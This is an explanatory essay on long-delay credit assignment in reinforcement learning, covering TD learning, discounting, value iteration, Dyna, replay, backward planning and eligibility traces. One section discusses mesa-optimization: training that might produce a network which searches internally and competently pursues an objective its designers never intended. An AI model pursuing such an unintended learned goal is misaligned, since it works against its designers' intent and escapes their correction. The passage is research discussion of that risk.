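# Long-delay credit assignment in reinforcement learning, and whether it replaces planning

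## Delayed reward and the two ways of dealing with it

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. Often the reward comes late. In chess, the result comes only after the last move, but the move that decided the game may have come forty moves earlier. The temporal credit assignment problem is to work out which earlier actions were responsible for a later reward. The computer scientist Marvin Minsky raised it in 1961, and *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues, 2023) quotes his observation that "each ultimate success is associated with a vast number of internal decisions".

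An agent can cope with delayed reward by planning, which means predicting, before it acts, where each available action would lead. Or it can act, wait for the outcome, and then adjust what it has stored so that the action responsible for a reward becomes more likely next time. Some AI safety researchers expect training on difficult tasks to produce networks that search internally for ways to reach a goal, possibly one their designers never intended. There may be less reason to expect such search if an agent can learn from delayed reward without looking ahead. Whether that follows depends on what the learning methods store and what kind of planning they are supposed to replace.

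### Rewards, returns and values

At each step $t$ the agent is in a state $s_t$ (roughly, everything it can tell about its situation), takes an action $a_t$ and receives a number, the reward $r_t$. Its policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the probability that it takes action $a$ in state $s$. An episode is one complete run, such as a single game, and ends at some last step $T$. The agent's aim is to maximise the return, the sum of the rewards from the present step to the end:

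$$G_t = \sum_{k=t}^{T} \gamma^{k-t}\, r_k$$

The discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, fixes how much later rewards count, because a reward $n$ steps away is multiplied by $\gamma^n$. With $\gamma = 1$ the return is a plain sum; with $\gamma = 0$ only the immediate reward matters. (The standard textbook, Sutton and Barto (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning*, numbers the reward for the action at step $t$ as $t+1$, a difference of labelling only.)

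A value function gives the return an agent can expect. The value of a state under a policy is $V^\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[G_t \mid s_t = s]$, and the value of an action in a state is $Q^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[G_t \mid s_t = s, a_t = a]$. An agent that knows the best achievable $Q$ doesn't need to look ahead, because it can choose the action with the highest value. Pignatelli and colleagues write that values transform "a signal dependent on the future into one dependent only on the present". Sutton and Barto call the central role of value estimation arguably the most important lesson of six decades of work in the field.

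The agent has to estimate these values from experience. Monte Carlo methods wait until the episode is over and then move each estimate a fraction $\alpha$ of the way towards the return that actually followed:

$$V(s_t) \leftarrow V(s_t) + \alpha\,[G_t - V(s_t)]$$

Temporal-difference (TD) learning waits only one step. It replaces the unknown rest of the return with the agent's own current estimate for the next state:

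$$V(s_t) \leftarrow V(s_t) + \alpha\,\delta_t, \qquad \delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

The quantity $\delta_t$ is the TD error, and updating one estimate from another is called bootstrapping. Sutton and Barto give the example of a driver who expects a 30-minute trip home and, after 25 minutes, is stuck in a jam with another 25 to go. A Monte Carlo learner revises the original estimate only after the driver gets home, while a TD learner starts shifting it towards 50 minutes during the jam.

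The two methods can reach different answers from the same data. In another of Sutton and Barto's examples, an observer sees eight short episodes. Seven start in state B and end immediately, six with a reward of 1 and one with no reward. The other starts in state A, moves to B with no reward, and ends with no reward. Monte Carlo learning estimates the value of A as 0, because 0 is the only return that ever followed A. TD learning, run repeatedly over the same episodes until its estimates settle, gives ¾, because A led to B and six of the eight visits to B ended with a reward of 1. Solving a model of the process, in which A always leads to B and B gives a reward of 1 three times in four, also gives ¾. TD learning reaches this answer without building the model, so learning from the past and planning with a model are less distinct than they seem.

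Some methods adjust the policy directly. If $\theta$ stands for the parameters of a network that computes the policy, the simplest policy gradient method changes them after each episode by a step proportional to

$$\Delta\theta = \sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\; G_t$$

The update raises the probability of each action in proportion to the return that followed it, whether or not the action contributed to that return. Over enough episodes the effects of irrelevant rewards cancel out, but longer delays increase the number of episodes needed.

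### A key, ninety-nine apples and a door

An agent faces the same task in every episode. At step 1 it either takes a key or leaves it, at first doing each half the time. At steps 2 to 100 it collects apples, and each of these 99 steps gives a reward of 0 or 5 with equal chance, whatever the agent did earlier. At step 101 it reaches a door, which gives a reward of 10 if the agent has the key and 0 if it does not. This is a simplified version of a task in *Optimizing Agent Behavior over Long Time Scales by Transporting Value* (Hung, Lillicrap and colleagues, 2018), where agents see a simulated room through a camera.

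Taking the key is the right choice and adds exactly 10 points, but random variation in the apple rewards makes that gain hard to detect. Each apple step gives 2.5 points on average with a variance of 6.25, so 99 of them give 247.5 on average with a variance of about 619, or a standard deviation of about 25. Episodes with the key therefore return 257.5 on average and episodes without it 247.5, both with a standard deviation of about 25. If one episode of each kind is picked at random, the one without the key has the higher return more than a third of the time.

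Averaging over episodes helps, but slowly. With $n$ episodes of each choice, the standard error of the difference between the two averages is $\sqrt{2 \times 619 / n}$. At $n = 50$ this is about 5, so the true gap of 10 is two standard errors from zero, a common rule of thumb for believing a difference is real. That takes a hundred episodes in total, which is a lot for one yes-or-no decision with a fixed answer, and the number needed grows in proportion to the number of apples. If the agent spent ten times as long in the orchard, it would need about 500 episodes of each choice.

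Hung and colleagues derive the general form of this for policy gradients. They define a signal-to-noise ratio as the squared length of the average update divided by the variance of the update, and show that, without discounting, it is approximately

$$\text{SNR} \approx \frac{\lVert \mathbb{E}[\Delta\theta] \rVert^2}{\mathrm{Var}\big[\sum_{\text{distractor}} r_t\big]\, C(\theta) + \mathrm{Var}[\Delta\theta \mid \text{no distractor}]}$$

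Here the distractor is the unrelated reward in the middle, and $C(\theta)$ does not depend on the rewards. Once the distractor's variance is large enough to dominate the denominator, doubling it roughly halves the ratio. The length of the delay does not appear in the formula, so a hundred steps without reward would add no noise of this kind. In one of the paper's tasks, where the reward from apples had a variance of 630, every agent without the new method failed to learn what to do at the start.

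One standard remedy is to subtract a baseline, a learned prediction of the return, so that the update depends on whether the episode went better than expected. In the key task, this removes the roughly 250 uninformative points the agent earns in every episode. It cannot remove the 25-point scatter, because nothing the agent knows at step 1 predicts how many points the apples will give.

Discounting is the most common remedy, but here it makes the problem worse. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward 100 steps away is multiplied by $0.99^{100} \approx 0.37$, so from step 1 the door is worth 3.7 points. The apple rewards are discounted less because most of them come sooner, and their standard deviation falls from 25 to about 16. This raises the number of episodes needed for each choice from 50 to about 160. With $\gamma = 0.96$, a value that Hung and colleagues also tried, the door is worth 0.17 points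 and the number passes 20,000. Discounting is common because it reduces the noise for decisions whose effects come soon, but the key's only effect comes at the end.

Discounting also changes what the agent is trying to do. Suppose the agent lost 4 points for picking up the key. Picking it up would still gain 6 points overall, but an agent that discounts at 0.99 would compare a loss of 4 with a benefit of 3.7 and leave the key. Statisticians call this kind of error bias, because more data does not average it away. Hung and colleagues estimate that a discounting agent looks ahead roughly a multiple of $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps, where $1/(1-\gamma)$ is 100 at a discount of 0.99. They regard discounting as the ultimate source of the difficulty with long delays.

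Bootstrapping also reduces noise but adds bias, because it updates estimates using other estimates that may still be wrong. Suppose the state includes whether the agent holds the key, and all estimates start at zero. The first time the agent opens the door, one-step TD learning changes only the estimate for step 101. In the next episode with the key, that estimate changes the one for step 100, and the reward's effect continues to move back one step per episode. The door's reward therefore cannot affect the value of picking up the key until the 101st such episode, and with a small $\alpha$ the first change is tiny. Until then, the estimates are systematically wrong. This bias fades with experience. Sutton and Barto report proofs that, for a fixed policy and a table of values, TD learning converges to the true values if the step size shrinks on a suitable schedule.

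### Looking ahead before acting

An agent that plans can avoid most of this difficulty if it has a world model, meaning knowledge of how actions change the environment that is good enough to predict what comes next. At step 1 it can predict two futures, one in which it reaches the door with the key and collects 10, and one in which it arrives without the key and collects nothing. The apples are the same in both futures, so they don't affect the comparison. The agent still has to learn that the key opens the door, but a few visits to the door would teach it that, because the reward comes immediately or not at all. The difficulty of the delay now lies entirely in the model, which must track across a hundred steps whether the agent has the key.

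Planning in this sense happens when the agent chooses an action, but the word is also used more broadly. Sutton and Barto count as planning any method of choosing what to do by considering possible situations before encountering them, and they distinguish two times at which an agent can do it. In background planning, the agent uses its model to generate simulated experience and improves its stored values or policy with it, well before it needs them for any particular choice. This can also be called training-time planning, a term that can include reusing stored real experience. In decision-time planning, the agent starts a new computation in each new state, uses the result to pick one action, and usually discards the rest. Monte Carlo tree search, which the Go program AlphaGo used, is an example. It simulates many continuations from the current position and concentrates on those that have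 gone well so far.

Decision-time planning delays each action, so Sutton and Barto recommend it where an agent can wait, as in chess. An agent that must react quickly does better to plan in advance. Gerald Tesauro, who designed the backgammon program TD-Gammon, found that deeper search improved its moves but made each one take longer. Search helped even though TD learning had already given the program a strong value function.

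Alver and Precup (2022), in *Understanding Decision-Time vs. Background Planning in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, compare decision-time and background planning with a learned model in tasks that require fast responses. Among the classical methods, background planning performed better. Among the modern ones, decision-time planning could perform as well or better, both when the agent was still learning its model and when it had to transfer its knowledge to a new task. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adopts their distinction between planning that directly improves behaviour during interaction and planning that improves the agent when it is not interacting.

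*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) notes that planning has many meanings in reinforcement learning and uses the word only for decision-time planning. By its definition, an agent plans if it forms possible sequences of future actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts under the influence of the result. The definition does not require a separate, explicit model, so one can ask whether a network trained without one has learned to plan. Internal search here means decision-time planning that a network carries out in its own activations, or in text it generates, without anyone having supplied a planner.

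Distinguishing planning during training from planning at decision time settles some disputes about whether credit assignment "replaces planning". A method that spreads credit backwards by replaying simulated experience may consist entirely of planning during training, yet produce an agent that only looks up answers once trained. Credit assignment has then replaced planning at decision time but not during training.

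### Why training might produce a network that searches

The safety concern is about internal search, and its best-known statement is *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019). The paper defines an optimizer as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score well on an objective it represents explicitly. A bottle cap keeps water in very reliably, but it isn't an optimizer because the person who designed it did the searching. The paper calls the training process the base optimizer. If that process produces a network that is itself an optimizer, the network is a mesa-optimizer.

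An agent's learned objective need not match the training objective. An agent that has learned to reach doors in mazes where every door is red may have learned to seek doors or to seek red things, and its training performance doesn't reveal which until it meets a blue door. If it has learned the wrong objective and also searches well, it would pursue that objective competently.

When would training favour such a network? Hubinger and colleagues start from the idea that good performance takes a certain amount of selection, which they measure in bits, one bit for each halving of the space of possible policies. Either the training process does the selecting and installs finished habits, or the network does some of it on the spot. Let $P$ be the selection that training can apply, $N$ the number of distinct situations, each needing its own policy, and $x$ the selection the network performs for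 itself in each situation. If building a network capable of $x$ uses up $f(x)$ of the training process's effort, the best choice is

$$x^* = \arg\max_x \; \frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x$$

Training has to divide its remaining effort among all $N$ situations, while the network can apply all of $x$ to the one it faces. If $f(x) = cx$, for example, each extra bit of internal search reduces the ready-made tuning for every situation by $c/N$ bits and adds a full bit of search, so there is a net gain as soon as $N$ is larger than $c$. Hubinger and colleagues rightly call this a toy model with questionable assumptions. A real network can do only so much computation before it must act, and situations overlap, so habits learned in one carry over to others.

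A training process biased towards simple solutions might find a general procedure for solving mazes even if it only ever saw one maze, because the procedure can take less space to store than the list of turns through one long maze. Memory that lasts from step to step also helps a network search, since it lets the network spread the computation out. But a penalty on computing time favours habits worked out in advance, and gradient descent, which improves a network through small changes, may never reach a search algorithm if a partly built one doesn't improve performance. Some tasks don't need search. In tic-tac-toe, for example, a few rules are enough to play perfectly.

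By this standard, the key-and-door task is more like tic-tac-toe than chess. It is hard to learn, but the right action at step 1 is the same in every episode, so once training has established that action, a fixed habit of taking the key works as well as any amount of planning. For search to be useful, the problem would have to change between episodes, for instance by including several objects and having the lock accept a different one each time, with clues the agent can read.

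Hubinger and colleagues discuss several properties of tasks, chiefly diversity and the need for compact policies, but not long horizons or sparse reward. Others have added these two, for several reasons. Longer tasks allow more variety. Two choices at each of 100 steps give about $10^{30}$ possible courses of action, so a trained agent will keep meeting situations that no stored habit quite fits. Long tasks also go wrong along the way, and Nate Soares argues in *ability to solve long horizon tasks correlates with wanting* that a system able to bring about a particular distant outcome despite unforeseen obstacles will behave as though it wants that outcome. Training is slow when reward comes only once per episode, and a network that worked out intermediate goals and checked its progress against them would have faster feedback than its training provides.

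None of this is a proof. Soares speaks of wanting only "in the behaviorist sense", which leaves open whether anything inside the system searches. In a reply, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano agrees that more powerful systems are more likely to want things in that sense but thinks Soares overstates the connection to long horizons. The essay *Gradient descent doesn’t select for inner search* goes further, arguing that because search takes extra computation, training could just as well produce controllers, which act on the gap between the present and the desired state, as a thermostat does. It makes an exception for domains with few regularities to exploit, such as randomized mazes. Better credit assignment seems likely to weaken the sparse-reward argument most, because that argument depends on learning from late reward being slow, whereas the argument from variety doesn't involve reward.

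If credit assignment became so good that an agent could learn from a reward a thousand steps later as easily as from one on the next step, the pressure towards internal search might disappear. The search might instead move into the training process or into whatever learned component assigns credit, or the pressure might stay the same.

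## Bellman backups as planning done during training

Some of the oldest algorithms in reinforcement learning do all their searching before the agent has to act. They rest on an equation that the mathematician Richard Bellman popularised in 1957. Let $V^*(s)$ be the best expected return that any policy can achieve from state $s$. It must equal the reward for the best next action plus the best return from wherever that action leads:

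$$V^*(s) = \max_a \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\,\big[\,r + \gamma V^*(s')\,\big]$$

Here $p(s' \mid s,a)$ is the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$, and $r$ is the reward for that transition. Sutton and Barto call solving this equation "akin to an exhaustive search" because the solution accounts for every possible future, its probability and its reward.

### Exhaustive lookahead, computed from the end

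Value iteration solves the equation for a known model by turning it into an update rule. It sets every value to zero, then sweeps through the states and replaces each $V(s)$ with the right-hand side, computed from the previous sweep's values. Each replacement is a Bellman backup. After $k$ sweeps, $V(s)$ is the most reward the agent can expect from its next $k$ actions, which is what a search $k$ moves deep would find.

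Sweeping takes far less computation than searching. Suppose the agent in the key-and-door task could also choose between two trees at each of the 99 apple steps. A forward search from step 1 would face about $10^{30}$ courses of action. But the task has only 201 states: step 1, and steps 2 to 101 each with and without the key. Every course of action that reaches step 50 with the key arrives at the same state, so value iteration computes that state's value once and reuses it.

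In the original task, without discounting, the values develop as follows. Each cell gives the value with the key, then without it.

| After sweep | Step 2 | Step 99 | Step 100 | Step 101 (door) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 / 2.5 | 2.5 / 2.5 | 2.5 / 2.5 | 10 / 0 |
| 2 | 5 / 5 | 5 / 5 | 12.5 / 2.5 | 10 / 0 |
| 3 | 7.5 / 7.5 | 15 / 5 | 12.5 / 2.5 | 10 / 0 |
| 100 | 257.5 / 247.5 | 15 / 5 | 12.5 / 2.5 | 10 / 0 |

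Each sweep moves the door's 10 points back one step, while the apples add the same amount with or without the key. The two choices at step 1 therefore have equal values through the first 100 sweeps. In the 101st, taking the key gets a value of 257.5 and leaving it gets 247.5. From then on, an agent at step 1 picks the larger of these two numbers without predicting anything about the door.

Most of those sweeps are unnecessary. A single sweep of 201 backups would be enough if it worked backward from the door to step 1 and used each new value immediately. But the method would still need a complete model and a value for every state. Backgammon has about $10^{20}$ states, so one sweep at a million backups per second would take about three million years.

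### The same backup from experience

Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989, makes this backup without a model:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\,\big[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\,\big]$$

Q-learning replaces the average over all possible next states with the next state that actually followed, and it moves the estimate only a fraction $\alpha$ of the way toward the new value, so that the estimate averages over many samples. Because of the max, the agent learns the values of the best policy even while it follows a worse one to gather experience. Q-learning converges under much the same condition on the step size as TD learning, provided the agent keeps trying every action in every state. The door's reward still moves back one step at a time, but each step now takes an episode of real experience instead of a brief computation.

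The kinship with planning is closest when the agent has a fixed batch of experience and goes over it repeatedly. In batch TD learning, the agent adds up the changes that the TD rule recommends across the whole batch, applies the total, and starts again until the values stop moving. At that point the recommended changes for each state must sum to zero:

$$\sum_{\text{visits to } s} \big[r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)\big] = 0 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad V(s) = \bar r(s) + \gamma \sum_{s'} \frac{n(s,s')}{n(s)}\, V(s')$$

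Here $n(s)$ counts the visits to $s$, $n(s,s')$ counts those that led to $s'$, and $\bar r(s)$ is the average reward that followed. The equation on the right is the Bellman equation of a model whose transition probabilities are the observed frequencies, which is the model that makes the data most likely. Sutton and Barto, who trace the result to Sutton (1988), call these values the certainty-equivalence estimate, because the agent would compute them if it were certain of that model. Monte Carlo learning on the same batch instead settles on the values that best fit the observed returns, which is why the two methods disagreed about state A in the eight-episode example.

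So batch TD learning is implicit model-based planning in the sense that it ends with exactly the values that planning with the best-fitting model would give. With $n$ states, TD learning stores $n$ numbers, while the model may take memory on the order of $n^2$ and solving it directly takes about $n^3$ operations.

In another sense the agent has no model at all. After the eight episodes it holds two numbers, ¾ for A and ¾ for B, which don't show that A leads to B. The values would be the same if A ended the episode immediately with a reward three times in four. If B stopped giving rewards, a planner with the model could lower its value for A as soon as it learned about the change at B. An agent with only the two values would keep valuing A at ¾ until it passed through A again or replayed the old transition. The transitions are recorded in the batch, and the agent loses that record when it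 discards the batch.

Matching the best-fitting model does not always help either. In the key task, episodes with the key and episodes without it pass through different sets of states, so the fitted model is two separate chains. The value at the start of each chain is the average return of its episodes, including all the noise from the apples. Batch TD and Monte Carlo learning therefore agree exactly, and the agent still needs about fifty episodes of each choice. A planner avoids the noise only if its model also specifies that the apples' rewards do not depend on the key, which a table with separate entries for the two cases cannot represent. TD learning has an advantage when different histories pass through the same states, as A and B did.

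The batch can also misrepresent the policy. If a policy takes two actions equally often, but one of them happens to make up 70% of the batch, batch TD learning weights them 70 to 30. *Reducing Sampling Error in Batch Temporal Difference Learning* (2020) shows that batch TD learning converges to inaccurate values for this reason, and proposes a correction that makes better use of the same data.

### Dyna and experience replay

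Going over a batch again is one way to use extra computation to learn more from the same data. Dyna, which Richard Sutton published in 1990, also does this, but it builds the model explicitly. In its simplest version, Dyna-Q, the agent takes a real step, makes a Q-learning update, and records in a table which state and reward followed. It then picks $n$ state-action pairs it has tried before, looks up the next state and reward the table predicts for each, and applies the same Q-learning update to each prediction as if it had just happened.

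Sutton and Barto test this on a maze of 47 states with a single reward at the goal. The first episode takes about 1,700 steps regardless of $n$, the number of planning updates per real step, because the agent has not yet found the reward. An agent without planning needs about 25 episodes to reach near-optimal performance, compared with about five for $n=5$ and three for $n=50$. Halfway through the second episode, the agent without planning has learned only the last move before the goal. The agent with $n=50$ has worked out a policy for much of the maze while still wandering near the start.

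Errors in Dyna's model carry over into its policy. In another maze, a shorter path opens after 3,000 steps, and the ordinary Dyna-Q agent never finds it. Its model doesn't include the new path, so more planning makes the agent less likely to explore and discover it. A variant that adds a bonus for actions it has not tried recently finds the path.

Experience replay needs no learned model. The agent stores its real transitions in a buffer and trains on random samples from it, as DQN did on Atari games. In *When to use parametric models in reinforcement learning?*, van Hasselt, Hessel and Aslanides (2019) count this as planning, because they define planning as any extra computation that improves predictions or behaviour without new data. In a deterministic environment, replaying a transition gives the same update as a perfect model would for that state and action. A learned model that starts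 from the same stored states can at best match the buffer, and its errors can make it worse.

Updating states in the wrong proportions can even make learning diverge. In one example, two states have features 1 and 2, and each state's value is its feature times a shared weight $w$. All rewards are zero, so the correct weight is 0. Suppose training keeps updating state 1 from transitions into state 2. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the target is $0.99 \times 2w = 1.98w$, which is further from zero than the current estimate $w$, so the weight grows without limit. Uniform replay of whole episodes prevents this because it also updates the destination states in proportion to how often they appear. A model may lead to states that the agent rarely or never samples for updates, and even a perfectly accurate model can cause this problem if the agent samples states in the wrong proportions.

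To test the argument at scale, van Hasselt and colleagues compared SimPLe, an agent that learned 26 Atari games from data simulated by its own model, with Rainbow DQN, a replay agent they adjusted for small amounts of data. Rainbow needed about 70,000 interactions with each game to match the median score SimPLe reached after 102,400, and by 100,000 its median was roughly 25% higher. It scored higher on 17 of the 26 games and used 3.2 million replayed transitions, while SimPLe used 15.2 million simulated ones. Later agents of both kinds have far exceeded these scores, but the comparison still supports the narrow claim that a learned model adds little if the agent uses it only to generate experience like that already in its replay memory.

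Unlike replay, a model lets the agent look ahead from its current state. In a rich environment, that exact state is unlikely to be in the buffer, and if it is, the buffer holds only what happened last time. In a small grid of four rooms, van Hasselt and colleagues had an agent search forward from its current position with a learned model, using Q-values at the end of each branch. Deeper search got it to the goal in fewer steps. Model errors also do less harm when the model is used this way, because the agent doesn't train on the imagined moves. If the model wrongly predicts a shortcut through a wall, the agent walks into the wall and learns from what actually happened.

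### Planning backwards

In the 47-state maze only the goal gives a reward, so early on nearly every backup replaces a zero with another zero. Dyna-Q picks its backups at random, so it wastes most of them. Sutton and Barto suggest working backwards instead, from states whose values have just changed. *Forethought and Hindsight in Credit Assignment* (Chelu, Precup and van Hasselt, 2020) studies agents that learn a backward model, which predicts the state and action that came before a given state.

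Their algorithm has the agent move from $s$ to $s'$, update the value of $s$ as usual, and then draw likely predecessors $\tilde s$ of $s$ from the backward model. It updates each of them towards the reward for the move plus the new value of $s$:

$$V(\tilde s) \leftarrow V(\tilde s) + \alpha\,\big[\,r(\tilde s, s) + \gamma V(s) - V(\tilde s)\,\big]$$

With one such step, the door's reward would move back two steps per episode instead of one. A planner that continued from each predecessor to the one before it could move the reward back to the key in a single episode.

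Backward planning is also less sensitive to errors in the model. When a forward model predicts wrongly, the agent updates a real state's value using a false future, so it misjudges a situation it will meet again. An error in a backward model instead leads the agent to update the value of an imagined earlier state, and if that state doesn't exist, the agent will never use the wrong value. But in a small grid, every cell the model can predict is real, so a wrong prediction gives a real cell a wrong value. In a neural network, all the values share weights, so updating an imagined state may also change the values of real ones. Experiments still suggest that backward planning has an advantage. In the four-room grid of van Hasselt and colleagues, it learned faster than forward planning, and when a fifth of moves went astray, forward planning never reached the best policy. Chelu and colleagues also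 found that random transitions hurt backward planning less, though very noisy rewards defeated both methods.

Whether forward or backward planning works better depends on how the environment's states connect. Chelu and colleagues built layered chains of states, without actions, and measured how quickly each method learned the values. Backward planning did better when 500 states fed into 50, which fed into 5, because an update about one state applies to many predecessors, and each state's value depends on few possible outcomes. Forward planning did better when 5 states fanned out to 50 and then 500. A state with hundreds of possible successors needs an average over all of them, which a forward model supplies in one update, whereas backward planning corrects the value one successor at a time. The advantage shifted from one method to the other as the proportions changed, with both true and learned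 models.

A backward model also goes out of date as the policy improves, because what usually comes before a state depends on how the agent behaves. Van Hasselt and colleagues suspect that this is why their backward planner, which learned quickly at first, ended up performing slightly worse than replay.

### Is value learning amortized search?

Amortization in machine learning means doing a computation during training so that a fast learned function can replace it at decision time. Sutton and Barto describe the optimal Q-function similarly, writing that it "effectively caches the results of all one-step-ahead searches". Those searches use values that already account for all later choices, so in effect the Q-function stores the results of the full search.

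Heuristic search, the classic form of decision-time planning, expands a tree of possible moves, estimates the values of the positions at its leaves and passes those values back to the root. Sutton and Barto point out that a program can do this as a series of one-step backups, working from the leaves to the root. Value iteration repeats the same one-step backup. Heuristic search applies it to states just ahead of the agent and usually discards the results, while value iteration applies it to every state in advance and keeps the results.

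The agent can then choose actions without searching at decision time. In the key task, it no longer has to predict a hundred steps ahead in every later episode, or even know that the door exists. If the stored values are exact, looking further ahead cannot improve the choice.

The saving depends on whether training covered the states the agent later meets. Tesauro's backgammon program learned from positions that arose in its own games, and Sutton and Barto think it may play badly in a large fraction of all positions, though mostly ones that never come up against experts. In a racetrack task with 9,115 reachable states, only 599 lie on a best route from the start. A method that backed up only the states visited in its own simulated drives needed 127,600 backups to find a good policy, against 252,784 for full sweeps, and it left about 290 states untouched. A car placed in one of those states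 would rely on the state's arbitrary initial value, whereas a planner with a model could work out what to do when it got there. A neural network gives an estimate even for states it has never seen, but that estimate is not guaranteed to agree with what a search would find.

Searching deeper helps when the values are wrong, partly because each backup shrinks errors. Pignatelli and colleagues note that a round of backups for a fixed policy multiplies the largest error by at most $\gamma$. With a discount of 0.99, ten rounds guarantee a reduction of only about 10%. Sutton and Barto attribute most of the benefit of search to focusing all the computation on the positions that might come next, which the stored values may cover poorly.

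The agent still does some search when it takes the max over actions. An agent that stores only $V$ needs a model to look one step ahead and compare where each action leads. An agent that stores $Q$ can pick the action with the highest value without a model. Choosing by $Q$ isn't planning by the definition Bush and colleagues use, because the agent forms no sequence of actions and predicts no consequences. It is closer to Hubinger and colleagues' definition of an optimizer, because the agent goes through its options and chooses the one with the highest explicit score. But programmers wrote that loop, and it covers only the actions available at the moment. A policy network trained with policy gradients need not have such a loop.

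Even this small search can favor actions whose values are overestimated. In one of Sutton and Barto's examples, the agent can end the episode with zero reward or move to a state with many actions, whose rewards average -0.1 but vary widely. A few of those actions look profitable by luck, and because the max selects them, Q-learning at first strongly prefers the losing move. Keeping two independent sets of estimates, one to choose the action and the other to evaluate it, removes nearly all of the effect.

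"Amortized search" accurately describes a table of values trained to convergence. For a neural network, the term describes the target of training but not how the network computes its answer. The Q-learning update trains the network to output accurate values, which it could do by recognising familiar situations or, where situations vary too much for that, by working through possible moves internally each time.

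## Eligibility traces and the two views of TD(λ)

One-step TD learning moves the door's reward back only one step per episode, because each TD error changes only the value of the state the agent has just left. An eligibility trace, a decaying record of recently visited states or actions, lets one TD error change the values of many earlier states at once. The standard algorithm that uses eligibility traces is TD(λ), which Richard Sutton published in 1988. Researchers describe it in two ways, one of which appears to require the agent to have information from the future.

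### The forward view

A learner can wait longer than one step, but less than a whole episode, before it falls back on its own estimates. The $n$-step return uses $n$ observed rewards and then the estimated value of the state reached:

$$G_t^{(n)} = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \dots + \gamma^{n-1} r_{t+n-1} + \gamma^n V(s_{t+n})$$

With $n = 1$ this is the one-step TD target, and when $n$ covers the rest of the episode it is the full return. The λ-return is a weighted average of all of them:

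$$G_t^\lambda = (1-\lambda)\sum_{n=1}^{T-t} \lambda^{n-1} G_t^{(n)} + \lambda^{T-t} G_t$$

The parameter λ lies between 0 and 1. At λ = 0.9, the one-step return has a weight of 0.1, the two-step return 0.09 and the three-step return 0.081, and the full return has the remaining weight. Setting λ to 0 gives one-step TD learning, and setting it to 1 gives Monte Carlo learning. In the forward view of TD(λ), the agent moves $V(s_t)$ a fraction α of the way towards $G_t^\lambda$.

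In the eight-episode example, an agent that trains on the episodes repeatedly with λ-returns until its estimates converge gives state A a value of ¾(1 − λ). At λ = 0.9 this is 0.075, which lies between the Monte Carlo answer of 0 and the TD answer of ¾. So λ sets how much the agent relies on the implicit best-fitting model versus the returns it observed.

### The same total, computed backwards

An agent that follows the forward view literally must wait until the episode ends. The backward view needs no waiting. Each state has a trace $e(s)$, which starts every episode at zero. At each step the agent multiplies all the traces by $\gamma\lambda$, adds 1 to the trace of the current state, and then updates every state in proportion to its trace:

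$$e_t(s) = \gamma\lambda\, e_{t-1}(s) + \mathbf{1}[s_t = s], \qquad V(s) \leftarrow V(s) + \alpha\,\delta_t\, e_t(s)$$

The symbol $\mathbf{1}[s_t = s]$ is 1 if the agent is in $s$ at step $t$ and 0 otherwise. This kind of trace is called "accumulating" because repeated visits add up.

Over an episode, the two views produce the same total change to every value, provided the values used in the calculation stay fixed until the episode ends. The proof takes two steps. The first rewrites the error of the λ-return as a sum of TD errors. From its definition, the λ-return satisfies

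$$G_t^\lambda = r_t + \gamma\big[(1-\lambda)V(s_{t+1}) + \lambda G_{t+1}^\lambda\big]$$

Subtracting $V(s_t)$ from both sides and collecting terms gives

$$G_t^\lambda - V(s_t) = \delta_t + \gamma\lambda\,\big[G_{t+1}^\lambda - V(s_{t+1})\big]$$

The bracket on the right is the same kind of error one step later, so the rule applies to it again, and so on to the end of the episode:

$$G_t^\lambda - V(s_t) = \sum_{k=t}^{T} (\gamma\lambda)^{k-t}\,\delta_k$$

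The second step adds up the updates for all visits and changes the order of the sum. For an episode of three steps, the weights are:

| | $\delta_1$ | $\delta_2$ | $\delta_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visit at step 1 | 1 | $\gamma\lambda$ | $(\gamma\lambda)^2$ |
| Visit at step 2 | 0 | 1 | $\gamma\lambda$ |
| Visit at step 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The forward view works through this table row by row: it takes one visit and collects all the later errors. The backward view works column by column: it takes one error and distributes it over all the earlier visits. In symbols, the total change to the value of a state $s$ is

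$$\alpha\sum_{t} \mathbf{1}[s_t = s] \sum_{k \ge t} (\gamma\lambda)^{k-t}\delta_k \;=\; \alpha\sum_{k} \delta_k \sum_{t \le k} (\gamma\lambda)^{k-t}\,\mathbf{1}[s_t = s] \;=\; \alpha\sum_k \delta_k\, e_k(s)$$

The inner sum in the middle expression is the trace. The argument also works without a table of values. For a neural network, the trace holds one number per weight, and each step adds the gradient of $V(s_t)$ instead of the 1 that the table version adds. Elelimy and White (2026) write out the proof for this general case in *On Adaptive Step Sizes for Eligibility Traces in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, again assuming that the weights stay fixed during the episode.

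### When the values change during the episode

Agents that use traces normally do change their values at every step, and the two views can then give very different updates. *True Online Temporal-Difference Learning* (van Seijen, Mahmood and colleagues, 2015) gives an example with a single state that leads back to itself until, after $T$ steps, the episode ends with a reward of 1. With γ and λ both equal to 1, the correct value is 1. Every TD error before the last is zero because the state's value cancels out. By the last step the trace has grown to $T$, so the update is $T\alpha(1 - V)$. With ten steps, a step size of 0.2 and a starting value of 0, the estimate jumps to 2, returns to 0 in the next episode, and keeps alternating between the two. With a step size of 0.3, the swings grow without limit.

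The problem is that the trace adds up ten corrections all measured from the same old estimate. An agent that made them one after another would reach $1 - 0.8^{10} \approx 0.89$, since each correction shrinks the gap left for the next. Van Seijen and colleagues turn this into an online version of the forward view. At every step, the agent goes back to its initial weights and updates each state visited so far, in order, towards a λ-return that stops at the current step. This gives sensible values throughout the episode, but the work per step grows with the episode's length.

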